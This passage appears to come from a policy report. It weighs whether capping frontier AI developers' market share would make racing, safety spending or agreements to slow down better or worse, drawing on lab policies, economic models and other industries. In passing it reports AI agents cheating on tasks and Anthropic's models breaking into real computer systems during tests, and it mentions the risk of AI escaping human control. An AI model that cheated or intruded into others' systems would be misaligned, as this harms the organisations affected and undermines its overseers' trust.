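Anthropic says it made the change because of its competitors. It argues in the policy that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

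Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains three promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
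| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises refers to market share, so a cap would affect them only by changing which companies reach that level of capability. If a cap helped a follower catch up, Anthropic would no longer have to delay as the leader. With more competitors, the promise to match careful ones would also apply less often, because it requires all of them to be careful. If each rival has an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all of them do is 51 percent with three rivals and 41 percent with four. A new rival would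 make it more likely that some company has a protection worth copying, but the promise to copy such protections is the weakest.

The promises don't apply when a capable, careless rival is close behind, though Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases they don't cover. If it justifies going ahead mainly by comparing itself with other developers, it must also publish an analysis of those developers, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

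It isn't clear whether the promises about highly capable models apply yet. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably had not met it. METR, an independent evaluator, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even if Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model, the leader's promise applies only if there is also clear evidence that no other developer will.

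The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it came out. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 but still applied it to its Astra model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

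Under this clause, OpenAI may weaken its safeguards only as far as those of the least careful capable developer. Adding capable developers would tend to lower that limit. If the strength of rivals' safeguards were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the weakest of three would average 25 and the weakest of four 20. The condition about overall risk offers less protection than it seems to, because OpenAI's own safeguards make less difference when other systems are less safe.

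### If every developer did more

If smaller developers would invest less in safety, a government could require every developer to do more safety work. Gan tests this policy in his three-developer model by raising the share of computing that each must devote to safety.

| Computing spent on safety | Speed of safety learning | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
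| 5% | 1.00 | 50% | 75.0% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 59% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 1.62 | 75% | 53.6% |

Five times as much safety computing lowers the risk by only 21 points, partly because the developers race faster. Better safety knowledge makes the months ahead less dangerous, so waiting another month prevents less harm, while the reward for leading stays the same. When developers spend 25 percent of their computing on safety, they put all the rest into capability research and leave none for customers.

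But diminishing returns explain more of the disappointing result than the faster race does. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing and that the other half grows with the square root of the share spent on it. Five times the computing therefore makes learning only 62 percent faster. Interpolating between his other results suggests the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if the developers had kept capability research at 50 percent, so the faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

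In this model, the size of the leadership prize affects the risk more than safety spending does. If a cap halved the share every developer spends on safety, from 10 to 5 percent, the risk would rise from 67.5 to 75 percent. If the cap also halved the leadership prize as a share of the industry's value, the risk would instead fall to 48.7 percent.

The comparison makes a cap look better than it should, because in Gan's model, how fast a developer learns about safety depends on the share of its computing spent on safety, not the amount. A developer with ten times the chips and the same share learns no faster, so the model leaves out cost spreading by assumption. If the amount mattered in the same way as the share, and every developer had a third less safety computing, learning would be about 9 percent slower. If the pace of research didn't change, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75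 to about 79 percent. The effect would probably be smaller in the example market, because only A shrinks while C and D grow.

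## What other industries show about competition and safety

Frontier developers have published too little about their safety spending to show whether competition makes them careless, but economists have measured the effect of competition on safety in other industries. More competition saved lives in English hospitals, but it increased the number of polluting cars that passed inspection in Chile and made credit ratings less reliable. The effect seems to depend partly on whether buyers can see quality, whether prices are fixed, whether the harm falls on third parties and whether companies gain by being first.

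### Competing at fixed prices

Kessler and McClellan (1999), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, studied heart attack patients on Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, from 1985 to 1994. Good hospitals attract patients from further away, which can make them look as if they face more competitors, so Kessler and McClellan used travel distances to predict where patients would go and measured market concentration from those predictions. From 1991, patients in the least competitive quarter of areas were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive quarter, and their treatment cost 8 percent more.

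In the 1980s, competition between hospitals raised costs, and it is unclear whether it saved lives. Kessler and McClellan attribute part of the later change to the spread of managed care, in which insurers bargain with hospitals over treatment and cost. The later result may therefore not hold where nobody monitors spending.

England provides a cleaner test, because the government changed the rules for all hospitals. From 2006, patients could choose between five hospitals, and hospitals received a fixed price for each treatment instead of bargaining with local health authorities. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared hospitals that had many rivals with hospitals that had few, before and after the reform. A 10 percent fall in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index reduced the death rate after heart attacks by 2.46 percent, or about a third of a percentage point from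 an average of 13.2 percent. Spending didn't rise. Before the reform, death rates had been higher where hospitals had more rivals. But the reform changed prices, choice and public information within a few years, so the study can't separate their effects.

Fixed prices matter because they leave hospitals with little to compete on except quality. Suppose a hospital receives $10,000 for an operation that costs it $8,000. It earns $2,000 from each extra patient and can't attract patients by charging less, so it has a reason to spend some of that money on better care. If it could set its own price, it might cut both the price and the care. If the fixed price were only $7,000, it would lose money on every operation and want fewer patients. Gaynor and colleagues report that when hospitals set their own prices, competition could in theory raise or lower quality, and that studies have found both effects.

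Even at fixed prices, the evidence is mixed. Gaynor and colleagues cite a study of Los Angeles in which Medicare patients with heart attacks or pneumonia died more often where hospitals had more competitors. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) found that patients' experiences got modestly worse after another hospital or chain bought their hospital, but that death and readmission rates didn't change significantly. The study compared 246 acquired hospitals with 1,986 others, according to HMP Global Learning Network. A buyer with no other hospital nearby would not have reduced local competition, which may partly explain the small effects.

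Garages that test car emissions for the state often compete at fixed prices too, but their customers want a certificate, and mostly other people breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests in New York State. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate, which averaged 93 percent, by just under 0.1 percentage points. At that rate, with one more competitor nearby, about one in every hundred cars that would have failed passes instead.

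The study is observational, and areas with many garages may differ from those with few in other ways. But garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars where more garages were nearby. The effect was also concentrated among older cars, whose tests are easier to manipulate. Garages in their first year responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

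The effect can be much larger where there was no competition before. In Chile, the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) used 15 million inspections of older cars to study what happened in 13 areas where the government let in another company. The pass rate for emissions at existing stations rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so they rejected about half as many cars. Air pollution rose by about 20 percent, but that figure should be treated with caution because the government added stations mainly where the number of cars was growing. Most of the increase in leniency came when a monopoly gained its first rival. Barahona and colleagues attribute the small effect in New York to its garages already having plenty of competitors.

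Chilean stations also became more lenient in checking whether cars were safe to drive, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers learn about a fault even when the car passes, and then repair it or drive more carefully. Drivers have much less reason to fix a dirty exhaust than bad brakes.

### Companies with a future to lose

Competition can also make a company less careful by reducing what it would lose if it failed. Economists call a bank's expected future profits its charter value, because a bank that fails loses its charter and those profits with it. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to earn a bank an extra $10 million or bankrupt it. Deposit insurance would repay the depositors, so they have little reason to object. The bank's expected gain is $5 million. If its charter value is $15 million, its expected loss is $7.5 million, so it declines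 the gamble. If competition halves the charter value, the expected loss falls to $3.75 million and the bank accepts.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American banks got into trouble in the 1980s after decades of stability. He found that growing competition had reduced charter values, and that banks had responded by taking more risks and holding less capital. His 1988 working paper used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Inflation and interest rates also swung widely in those years, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of competition.

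Later research reached the opposite conclusion. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló pointed out in 2005 that banks with little competition charge higher interest, which makes their borrowers more likely to default. In a 2006 study with Abu Jalal, they found that banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail, in the United States and in a large international sample. More competition can therefore make a bank more willing to gamble while making its ordinary loans safer, and economists still disagree about which effect is larger.

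Credit rating agencies also have future profits to protect. A company that issues a bond pays for the rating and wants a high one, and investors may not learn for years whether the rating was right. An agency can resist pressure from its customers partly because a good reputation will bring in business later. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the effects of the agency Fitch's growth. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, at the expense of Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P).

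Where Fitch gained more of the market, Moody's and S&P gave higher credit ratings, and those ratings became less informative. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as sound, compared with only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others. This is evidence against another explanation for the pattern, that Fitch grew fastest where defaults were hard to predict. But their result on competition may not apply far beyond corporate bonds. They cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies improved when the only agency gained a competitor. In another study they cite, competition had good effects among stock analysts, whose forecasts prove right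 or wrong much sooner than bond ratings do.

In nuclear power, market pressure seems to have favoured safety. From the late 1990s, American utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the ones that utilities kept and found that safety improved after the sales, though some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. Her article *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014) explains that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents. A reactor that has to shut down earns nothing. But changing who owns the plants and how they earn money isn't the same as adding competitors, and federal inspectors monitored all the plants throughout.

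### Racing to publish

Scientists compete for credit, and most of it goes to whoever publishes first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The biologists deposit their results in a shared database that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein ranked proteins by how many citations a structure was likely to attract, using only what scientists knew before starting work on it. Proteins near the top of the ranking were 60 percent more likely than those near the bottom to have teams racing to solve them. Teams finished them more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the difference between an average structure and one in the bottom quarter.

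To check whether promising proteins were simply harder to solve, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to cover many kinds of protein and that cared less about publishing first. In those groups, quality fell less as a protein's promise rose. Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that varied how much competition scientists expected. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks.

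In this study, the database published its quality scores and teams rushed anyway, so publishing safety scores may not be enough to stop AI developers from hurrying. The reward for winning was also fairly modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that the winners of these races got more attention, but that the losers were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. If AI developers behave like these biologists, a cap that shrank the reward for leading without removing it might leave much of the rush in place.

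Other teams later redid many of the poor structures and eventually recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total. AI developers can also repair many faults after a release, but they couldn't undo a catastrophe.

### Where frontier AI falls on the four conditions

The table sorts the industries by the four conditions. The last column shows what happened to quality or safety when competition increased or, for nuclear power, when plants began selling at market prices.

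| Industry | Can buyers see quality? | Are prices fixed? | Who bears the harm? | Is being first rewarded? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Yes | Patients | No | Better |
| Emissions tests | Yes, but they want a pass | Yes | Mostly outsiders | No | Worse |
| Corporate bond ratings | Only years later | No | Investors, who don't pay for the rating | No | Worse |
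| Banks | Insured depositors have little reason to look | Partly | Partly the deposit insurer | No | Disputed |
| Structural biology | Yes | No prices | Later researchers | Yes | Worse |
| Nuclear power | They notice shutdowns, not the risk of a meltdown | No, after the sales | Owners for shutdowns, mostly the public for a meltdown | No | Better |

Six industries are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, but who bears the harm seems to matter most. Competition helped when poor quality hurt the customer or the company itself, and did damage when poor quality mainly hurt others. The Chilean inspections support this, because the same stations became more lenient about both exhaust fumes and mechanical faults, but only the fumes caused measurable harm.

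On the first condition, buyers of frontier AI can see some kinds of quality. People who give work to an AI agent will often notice if it cheats, and independent testers publish how often each model cheats. But nobody can yet measure how likely a model is to escape human control. It is also unclear how much buyers care about the safety information they have. Anthropic, the best-rated developer, has the highest known revenue, but DeepSeek, one of the worst-rated, leads OpenRouter in tokens.

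The English hospital result is a poor guide to frontier AI because AI prices are not fixed. DeepSeek, for example, charges a small fraction of what Anthropic does. A developer can win customers by charging less, and one way to cut prices is to spend less on safety.

Who is harmed depends on the danger. A model's wrong answer mostly hurts the customer, but when Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests, the victims were other organisations. Most of the people harmed by a biological weapon or an AI that escaped control would have no contract with the developer.

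Being first brings customers, though OpenAI's early lead in revenue didn't last. The biologists' behaviour suggests that even a short lead can be worth rushing for. If AI takes over most AI research, being first could become far more valuable.

No single industry matches frontier AI on all four conditions. For everyday reliability, hospitals are a reasonable comparison, except that AI developers set their own prices. Misuse is more like emissions testing, because a customer who wants help with a weapon wants the safeguards to fail, just as the owner of a dirty car wants to pass. The timing of releases resembles the race to publish protein structures. For rare catastrophes, the best match is probably credit ratings. In both industries, a few large companies rely on their reputations, mistakes can take years to show, and much of the damage falls on people who aren't the company's customers.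 But bond issuers want inflated ratings, while most AI customers don't want a dangerous model.

Most of these comparisons suggest that stronger competition would make frontier AI less safe, at least for the dangers that worry people most. Nuclear power is the main exception. It suggests that market pressure can improve safety when safety precautions also keep the product working and inspectors are watching.

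The research on emissions tests may apply more to the companies that test AI models than to those that build them. If developers could choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that failed a model would risk losing a customer. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each inspection market to a single company or, failing that, assigning each driver to a station and making it hard to switch. A government could apply either idea to AI audits, whether or not it capped developers' market share.

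### How a cap differs from more competition

None of these studies examined a cap on market share. Most compare markets or projects that have more competitors with ones that have fewer. The growth of Fitch comes closest to what a cap would do, because Moody's, S&P and Fitch all existed throughout and the market became more evenly divided among them. But Moody's and S&P were free to win their customers back, and a developer at its cap would not be.

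That difference could weaken both the good and the bad effects of competition on the leader. In the example market, developer A could lose a third of its demand because of poor safety before its sales fell below the cap. A hospital in this position would have less reason to improve its care to attract patients. Likewise, a garage with all the customers it was allowed would have no reason to pass dirty cars. Developers C and D would still have room to grow, so they would face more competitive pressure than A.

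Evidence from New York's garages suggests that newcomers pose the greater risk. Bennett and colleagues report that about three-quarters of new garages stopped testing within two years, which left many of them with little future business to protect. A cap might reduce this risk in AI, because it would reserve customers for smaller developers and give them more to lose.

The studies of banks and biologists also show that future profits can make a company careful when it already expects to keep them and a disaster would end them, but can make it hurry when it can win them only by being first. A cap reduces both kinds of profit for A, so the net effect on its safety is uncertain. For C and D, the cap raises the profits they can count on and limits what they could win by getting far ahead. Both changes should make C and D more careful, unless they skimp on safety to win the customers A turns away.

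The English hospital result gives a rough idea of how much concentration itself might matter. The 30 percent cap in the example market lowers the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 19 percent, and a drop of that size in English hospitals would mean about 5 percent fewer deaths after heart attacks. If it changed AI accidents by a similar percentage, in either direction, the effect would be much smaller than the 20 percent rise in harm in the earlier example, where the cap moves customers to less careful developers. The ratings study suggests that effects can be much larger, since S&P's ratings lost more than two-thirds of their predictive power on the measure above.

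### Failures that are too rare to count

All of these studies measure failures that happen often enough to count, such as deaths after heart attacks, defaults and failed emissions tests. With 28 million tests, Bennett and colleagues could detect a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point. AI catastrophes can't be measured this way. If four developers each carry an independent 2 percent risk a year, as in the earlier example, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 45 percent. If competition doubled each developer's risk, that chance would still be 20 percent, so the increase could easily go unnoticed for a decade.

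Common failures may also be a poor guide to rare ones. A company that owns a nuclear plant has a strong commercial reason to prevent faults that shut down the reactor. It has less reason to guard against a meltdown that would cost far more than the company is worth, because it couldn't pay for most of the damage. AI developers could likewise get better at fixing the faults their customers notice while doing little about dangers that haven't yet materialised. The *AI Safety Index* already shows a gap of this kind, since even the two best-rated developers got a D+ for their preparations against loss of control.

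## Whether a cap would make agreements to slow down easier

If developers hurry because each fears the others will release first, they could all gain by agreeing to slow down. A cap might add another developer that has to agree, but it would also make developers closer in size and limit what any of them could gain by breaking the agreement.

### The temptation to break an agreement

Suppose *N* equal developers share a prize worth 1 in every period as long as they all keep an agreement. A developer that breaks it takes the whole prize once, and after that nobody earns anything. Let δ be the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next period. Keeping the agreement is worth 1/*N* + δ/*N* + δ²/*N* + …, or 1/(*N*(1 − δ)), to each developer. Breaking it is worth 1. The agreement therefore lasts only if δ is at least 1 − 1/*N*, which is 0.50 for two developers, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and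 0.80 for five.

A period here is the time the other developers need to notice cheating and respond. At the discount rate Gan uses, 0.25 percent a month, four developers could keep an agreement even if cheating went unnoticed for nine years. Impatience is therefore a small problem compared with the chance that the race ends before the next period. If developers see a 30 percent chance of that in each period, perhaps because an outsider could win, δ is at most 0.70, which is high enough for three developers to keep an agreement but too low for four.

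Experiments also suggest that smaller groups cooperate more easily. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler had people play companies that repeatedly chose how much to produce. The players would have earned most if they had all held back production. Some pairs did this. Groups of three usually produced about as much as theory predicts when each player pursues their own profit, and groups of four or five never held back.

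This evidence suggests that frontier AI already has too many serious developers for an unspoken agreement to slow down. But real developers can talk to each other. In a later experiment on prices, *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), Miguel Fonseca and Normann let some groups talk and found that this raised profits at every group size. A fourth developer may therefore do less harm to an agreement if the law lets developers negotiate openly.

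### Developers of similar size

If developers have unequal shares, the smallest has the most to gain by cheating. A developer with share *s* of the prize keeps the agreement only if δ is at least 1 − *s*. In the example market, A has 45 percent and needs a δ of at least 0.55, while D has 10 percent and needs at least 0.90. A 30 percent cap raises D's share to 16 percent, which lowers its threshold to 0.84.

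The cap also limits what D can gain by breaking the agreement, because D can grow only to 30 percent of the market. But its three rivals can't punish it as severely, because together they may serve at most 90 percent, which leaves D with 10. D then compares 16 in every period with 30 once and 10 afterwards, and it keeps the agreement if δ is at least 0.70. If its rivals could take all its customers, a δ of 0.47 would be enough.

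| Developers' shares | δ the smallest needs if a cheat can win everything | δ it needs if the cap holds |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 30, 15, 10 (no cap) | 0.90 | – |
| 30, 30, 24, 16 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 30, 30, 20, 15, 5 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

In the last row, a small fifth developer has entered because of the cap. The agreement is then harder to keep than with four capped developers, but still easier than with no cap. If developers expect the winner of the race to escape the cap, the middle column applies, and the newcomer makes the agreement harder to keep than it was at the start.

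Olivier Compte, Frédéric Jenny and Patrick Rey studied a similar problem in *Capacity Constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (2002). They found that when an industry has little spare capacity, companies of unequal size have more trouble colluding on prices. The largest company gains most by undercutting the others, and its small rivals lack the capacity to punish it. In their model the largest company is the most likely to break the agreement, while in the calculation above it is the smallest. In both cases, a cap would make an agreement easier to keep by bringing the companies closer in size.

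Price cartels fix each member's market share because a company that isn't allowed to gain customers has little reason to cut its prices. In the 1990s, the makers of vitamins A and E gave each cartel member a set percentage of sales and compared figures to see who had exceeded it. Under a legal cap, a regulator would set the limit and collect the figures, so developers could find it easier to keep prices high without talking to each other. That would hurt customers and might not slow research at all.

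### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model an agreement about development speed. Two companies each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), which they can change at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. When that company is above it, both face a risk of catastrophe that can grow with how far above it is, and a catastrophe permanently ends profits for both.

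A company's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's. Both companies therefore earn more when they advance together. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*. Whether pacing lasts depends on how dangerous racing is.

| Hazard from racing | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | The companies race, and pacing can't last |
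| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing can last |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing can last, and constant racing can't |

The lower limit is the growth in profit that the companies give up when they slow down together. The upper limit is what a company gives up if it slows down alone, since its rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows down. For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and the threshold rises at half of full speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1.0. Faster safety research lowers both limits, to 0.1 and 0.2 if the threshold rises at 90 percent of full speed.

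Between the limits, each company needs to believe that the other will slow down too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 0.9 and the leader is slightly ahead, on the threshold. If the leader slows until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

When pacing does last, the follower races and the leader lets it catch up, either by moving along the threshold or, if it is already above it, by pausing. Sometimes the leader does best to race a little further before pausing. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader would have to give up so much growth and take on so much risk while waiting that it never stops racing. An agreement may therefore fail if it is made late, even if it would have held earlier.

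Secrecy weakens pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that see each other's models only after a delay, when the models are deployed. If that delay is six months and the threshold rises at half of full speed, a company that secretly races will have a lead of three months' full-speed work when its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't undo that lead.

In the middle range of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.09 units of the model's time if the hazard beyond the threshold is a constant 0.6, and 0.61 if it is 0.9. The maximum is longer at the higher hazard because cheating is also more dangerous to the cheat. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

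They don't consider a cap, but we can use their formulas to work out what happens if it becomes harder to take a rival's customers. Suppose taking customers accounts for half of α and all of β, and a cap halves those contributions. Then α falls from 2 to 1.5 and β from 1 to 0.5. The lower limit stays at 0.5, so the cap doesn't make pacing possible at any lower hazard. The upper limit falls from 1.0 to 0.75, so at a hazard of 0.9 the companies could no longer get stuck in a constant race. At a hazard of 0.6, the longest delay that pacing can survive more than doubles, to 0.20.

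A cap could thus help two developers slow down if they already have reason to. The model includes only two companies, so it can't show how much of this benefit a newcomer would cancel. The sales figures that a regulator collects to enforce a cap would not include information about unreleased AI models.

### When only one developer slows down

Gan compares restraint by one developer with a common rule that binds them all. In his main scenario, the common rule that is best for the three developers cuts research to 0.06 percent of their computing and lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent. If only one developer adopts that limit, the other two cut research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent.

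| Limit on research | Rivals' research if one developer obeys | Risk if one developer obeys | Risk if all three obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% of computing | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each row, the single developer achieves less than a third of what the common rule would. A less drastic rule also achieves less. The best rule that delays the end of the takeoff by no more than a year leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the unrestricted common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

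A voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold in this model. At the agreed pace, another month of delay removes a hazard of 0.25 percent, but a racing developer would wait only if the month removed at least 8.3 percent. If a cap halved the prize as a share of the industry's value, that threshold would still be 4.5 percent. Even with no prize, it would be 0.75 percent.

Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary agreements than Fudenberg and Koh, mainly because each developer in his model chooses one research share for the whole takeoff and so can't threaten to speed up if another cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that threat can sustain an agreement. How well the threat works in practice depends on how quickly developers can detect cheating.

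A cap could make rivals speed up when one developer slows down. When one developer slows a little, each rival's chance of winning rises, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, but it can also gain more from extra speed. By Gan's formula, rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer keeps even if it loses, which is 3 times for three developers and 8 times for four. In his main scenario, which has three developers, the prize is exactly 3 times that amount, so rivals don't react to a small slowdown. A cap that shrank the prize or added a fourth developer would make them speed up slightly.

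### The dispute of 2026

Developers began to ask publicly for a way to slow down in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

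OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had already paused its training because of the security breach at Hugging Face. In September, Amodei published a longer call to slow capability research until safety research and institutions caught up. Fudenberg and Koh write that Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him.

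American antitrust law is an obstacle to agreements to slow down, because it restricts agreements between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter developers from joint safety testing and sharing information, even where the benefits are clear. An agreement to pause carries more legal risk than either. A Lawfare article on the legality of a joint pause calls such a pause the sharpest form of the antitrust problem and perhaps the most valuable kind of cooperation.

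A lawsuit in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

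Antimonopoly writers were just as suspicious, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some senators were more sympathetic, and earlier in the year they had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

A social media post, apparently by someone at Anthropic and archived by the newsletter The Code, responds to the charge that leading developers want a slowdown to protect themselves from competitors. It says Anthropic would prefer to slow only the very best models and let developers that are catching up continue. That would lose the leaders business instead of protecting them.

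The government chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and no provisions on the speed of development, though its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

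Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety while backing a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The vice president spoke of working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

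In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speed as before. The accord's audits could still lead developers to do more safety work. But even with 25 percent of computing used for safety, the chance of catastrophe is 53.6 percent in a race, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule on research.

Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption but would welcome official guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects their views on how the law should treat a coordinated slowdown. Several suggested that the Justice Department or the FTC could review a specific plan and say in advance whether it intended to object. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they wouldn't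 protect the public on their own.

Guidance may not be enough for a real slowdown. An earlier Lawfare article proposes that the agencies judge good-faith safety research by the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an agreement's effects on competition instead of condemning it automatically. But one of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors doubted that a court may weigh a safety benefit against a loss of competition at all, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, cheap work would endanger the public, and the court rejected that argument.

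As of early December, Congress does not appear to have passed an exemption, and developers have no clear legal permission to agree on a slower pace.

### Who would have to agree

A cap changes who must agree only if it changes who is at the frontier. Under the form of pacing described in the archived post, a developer that stays a year behind doesn't need to take part. If a cap gave developers C and D more customers but they remained behind, the same leaders could still make the agreement. If the extra revenue brought C to the frontier, C would have to join, and it might be reluctant to slow down just as it began to catch up.

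A cap might make the leading developer, A, easier to persuade to slow down. A has more demand than the cap lets it serve, so it could delay its next model for some time without losing any revenue the cap allows. This makes no difference if A mainly worries that a rival will build much more powerful AI first.

The leading American companies have made Chinese developers' participation a condition of slowing down. An American cap wouldn't give Chinese developers a reason to join an agreement, and it could make them less willing if it sent them customers.

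### Whether outsiders would trust it

Critics who accuse the largest AI companies of using a slowdown to protect themselves from competition fear that it would freeze the market while those companies are ahead. A cap would address part of this concern, since no developer could use the pause to take over the market. Congress could grant developers an antitrust exemption only if they accepted a cap, which would make it harder to argue that they wanted the exemption in order to dominate.

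The combination could also look worse than either policy alone. Developers would be allowed to restrict innovation together, and each would have a limit on its sales, much like the vitamin cartel's quotas. Customers could face both slower progress and higher prices, and they would have trouble telling how much of the delay was for safety. An exemption that covered only the pace of research, and left price agreements illegal, would reduce this risk. So would publishing the results of outside inspections, which the White House accord doesn't require.

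Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by limiting the pace of AI development by law. Developers wouldn't need an agreement with each other to follow that limit, so they wouldn't need an antitrust exemption. The number of developers would then matter mainly because inspectors would have to check each one's unreleased models and research computing.

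## What happened when governments capped market shares

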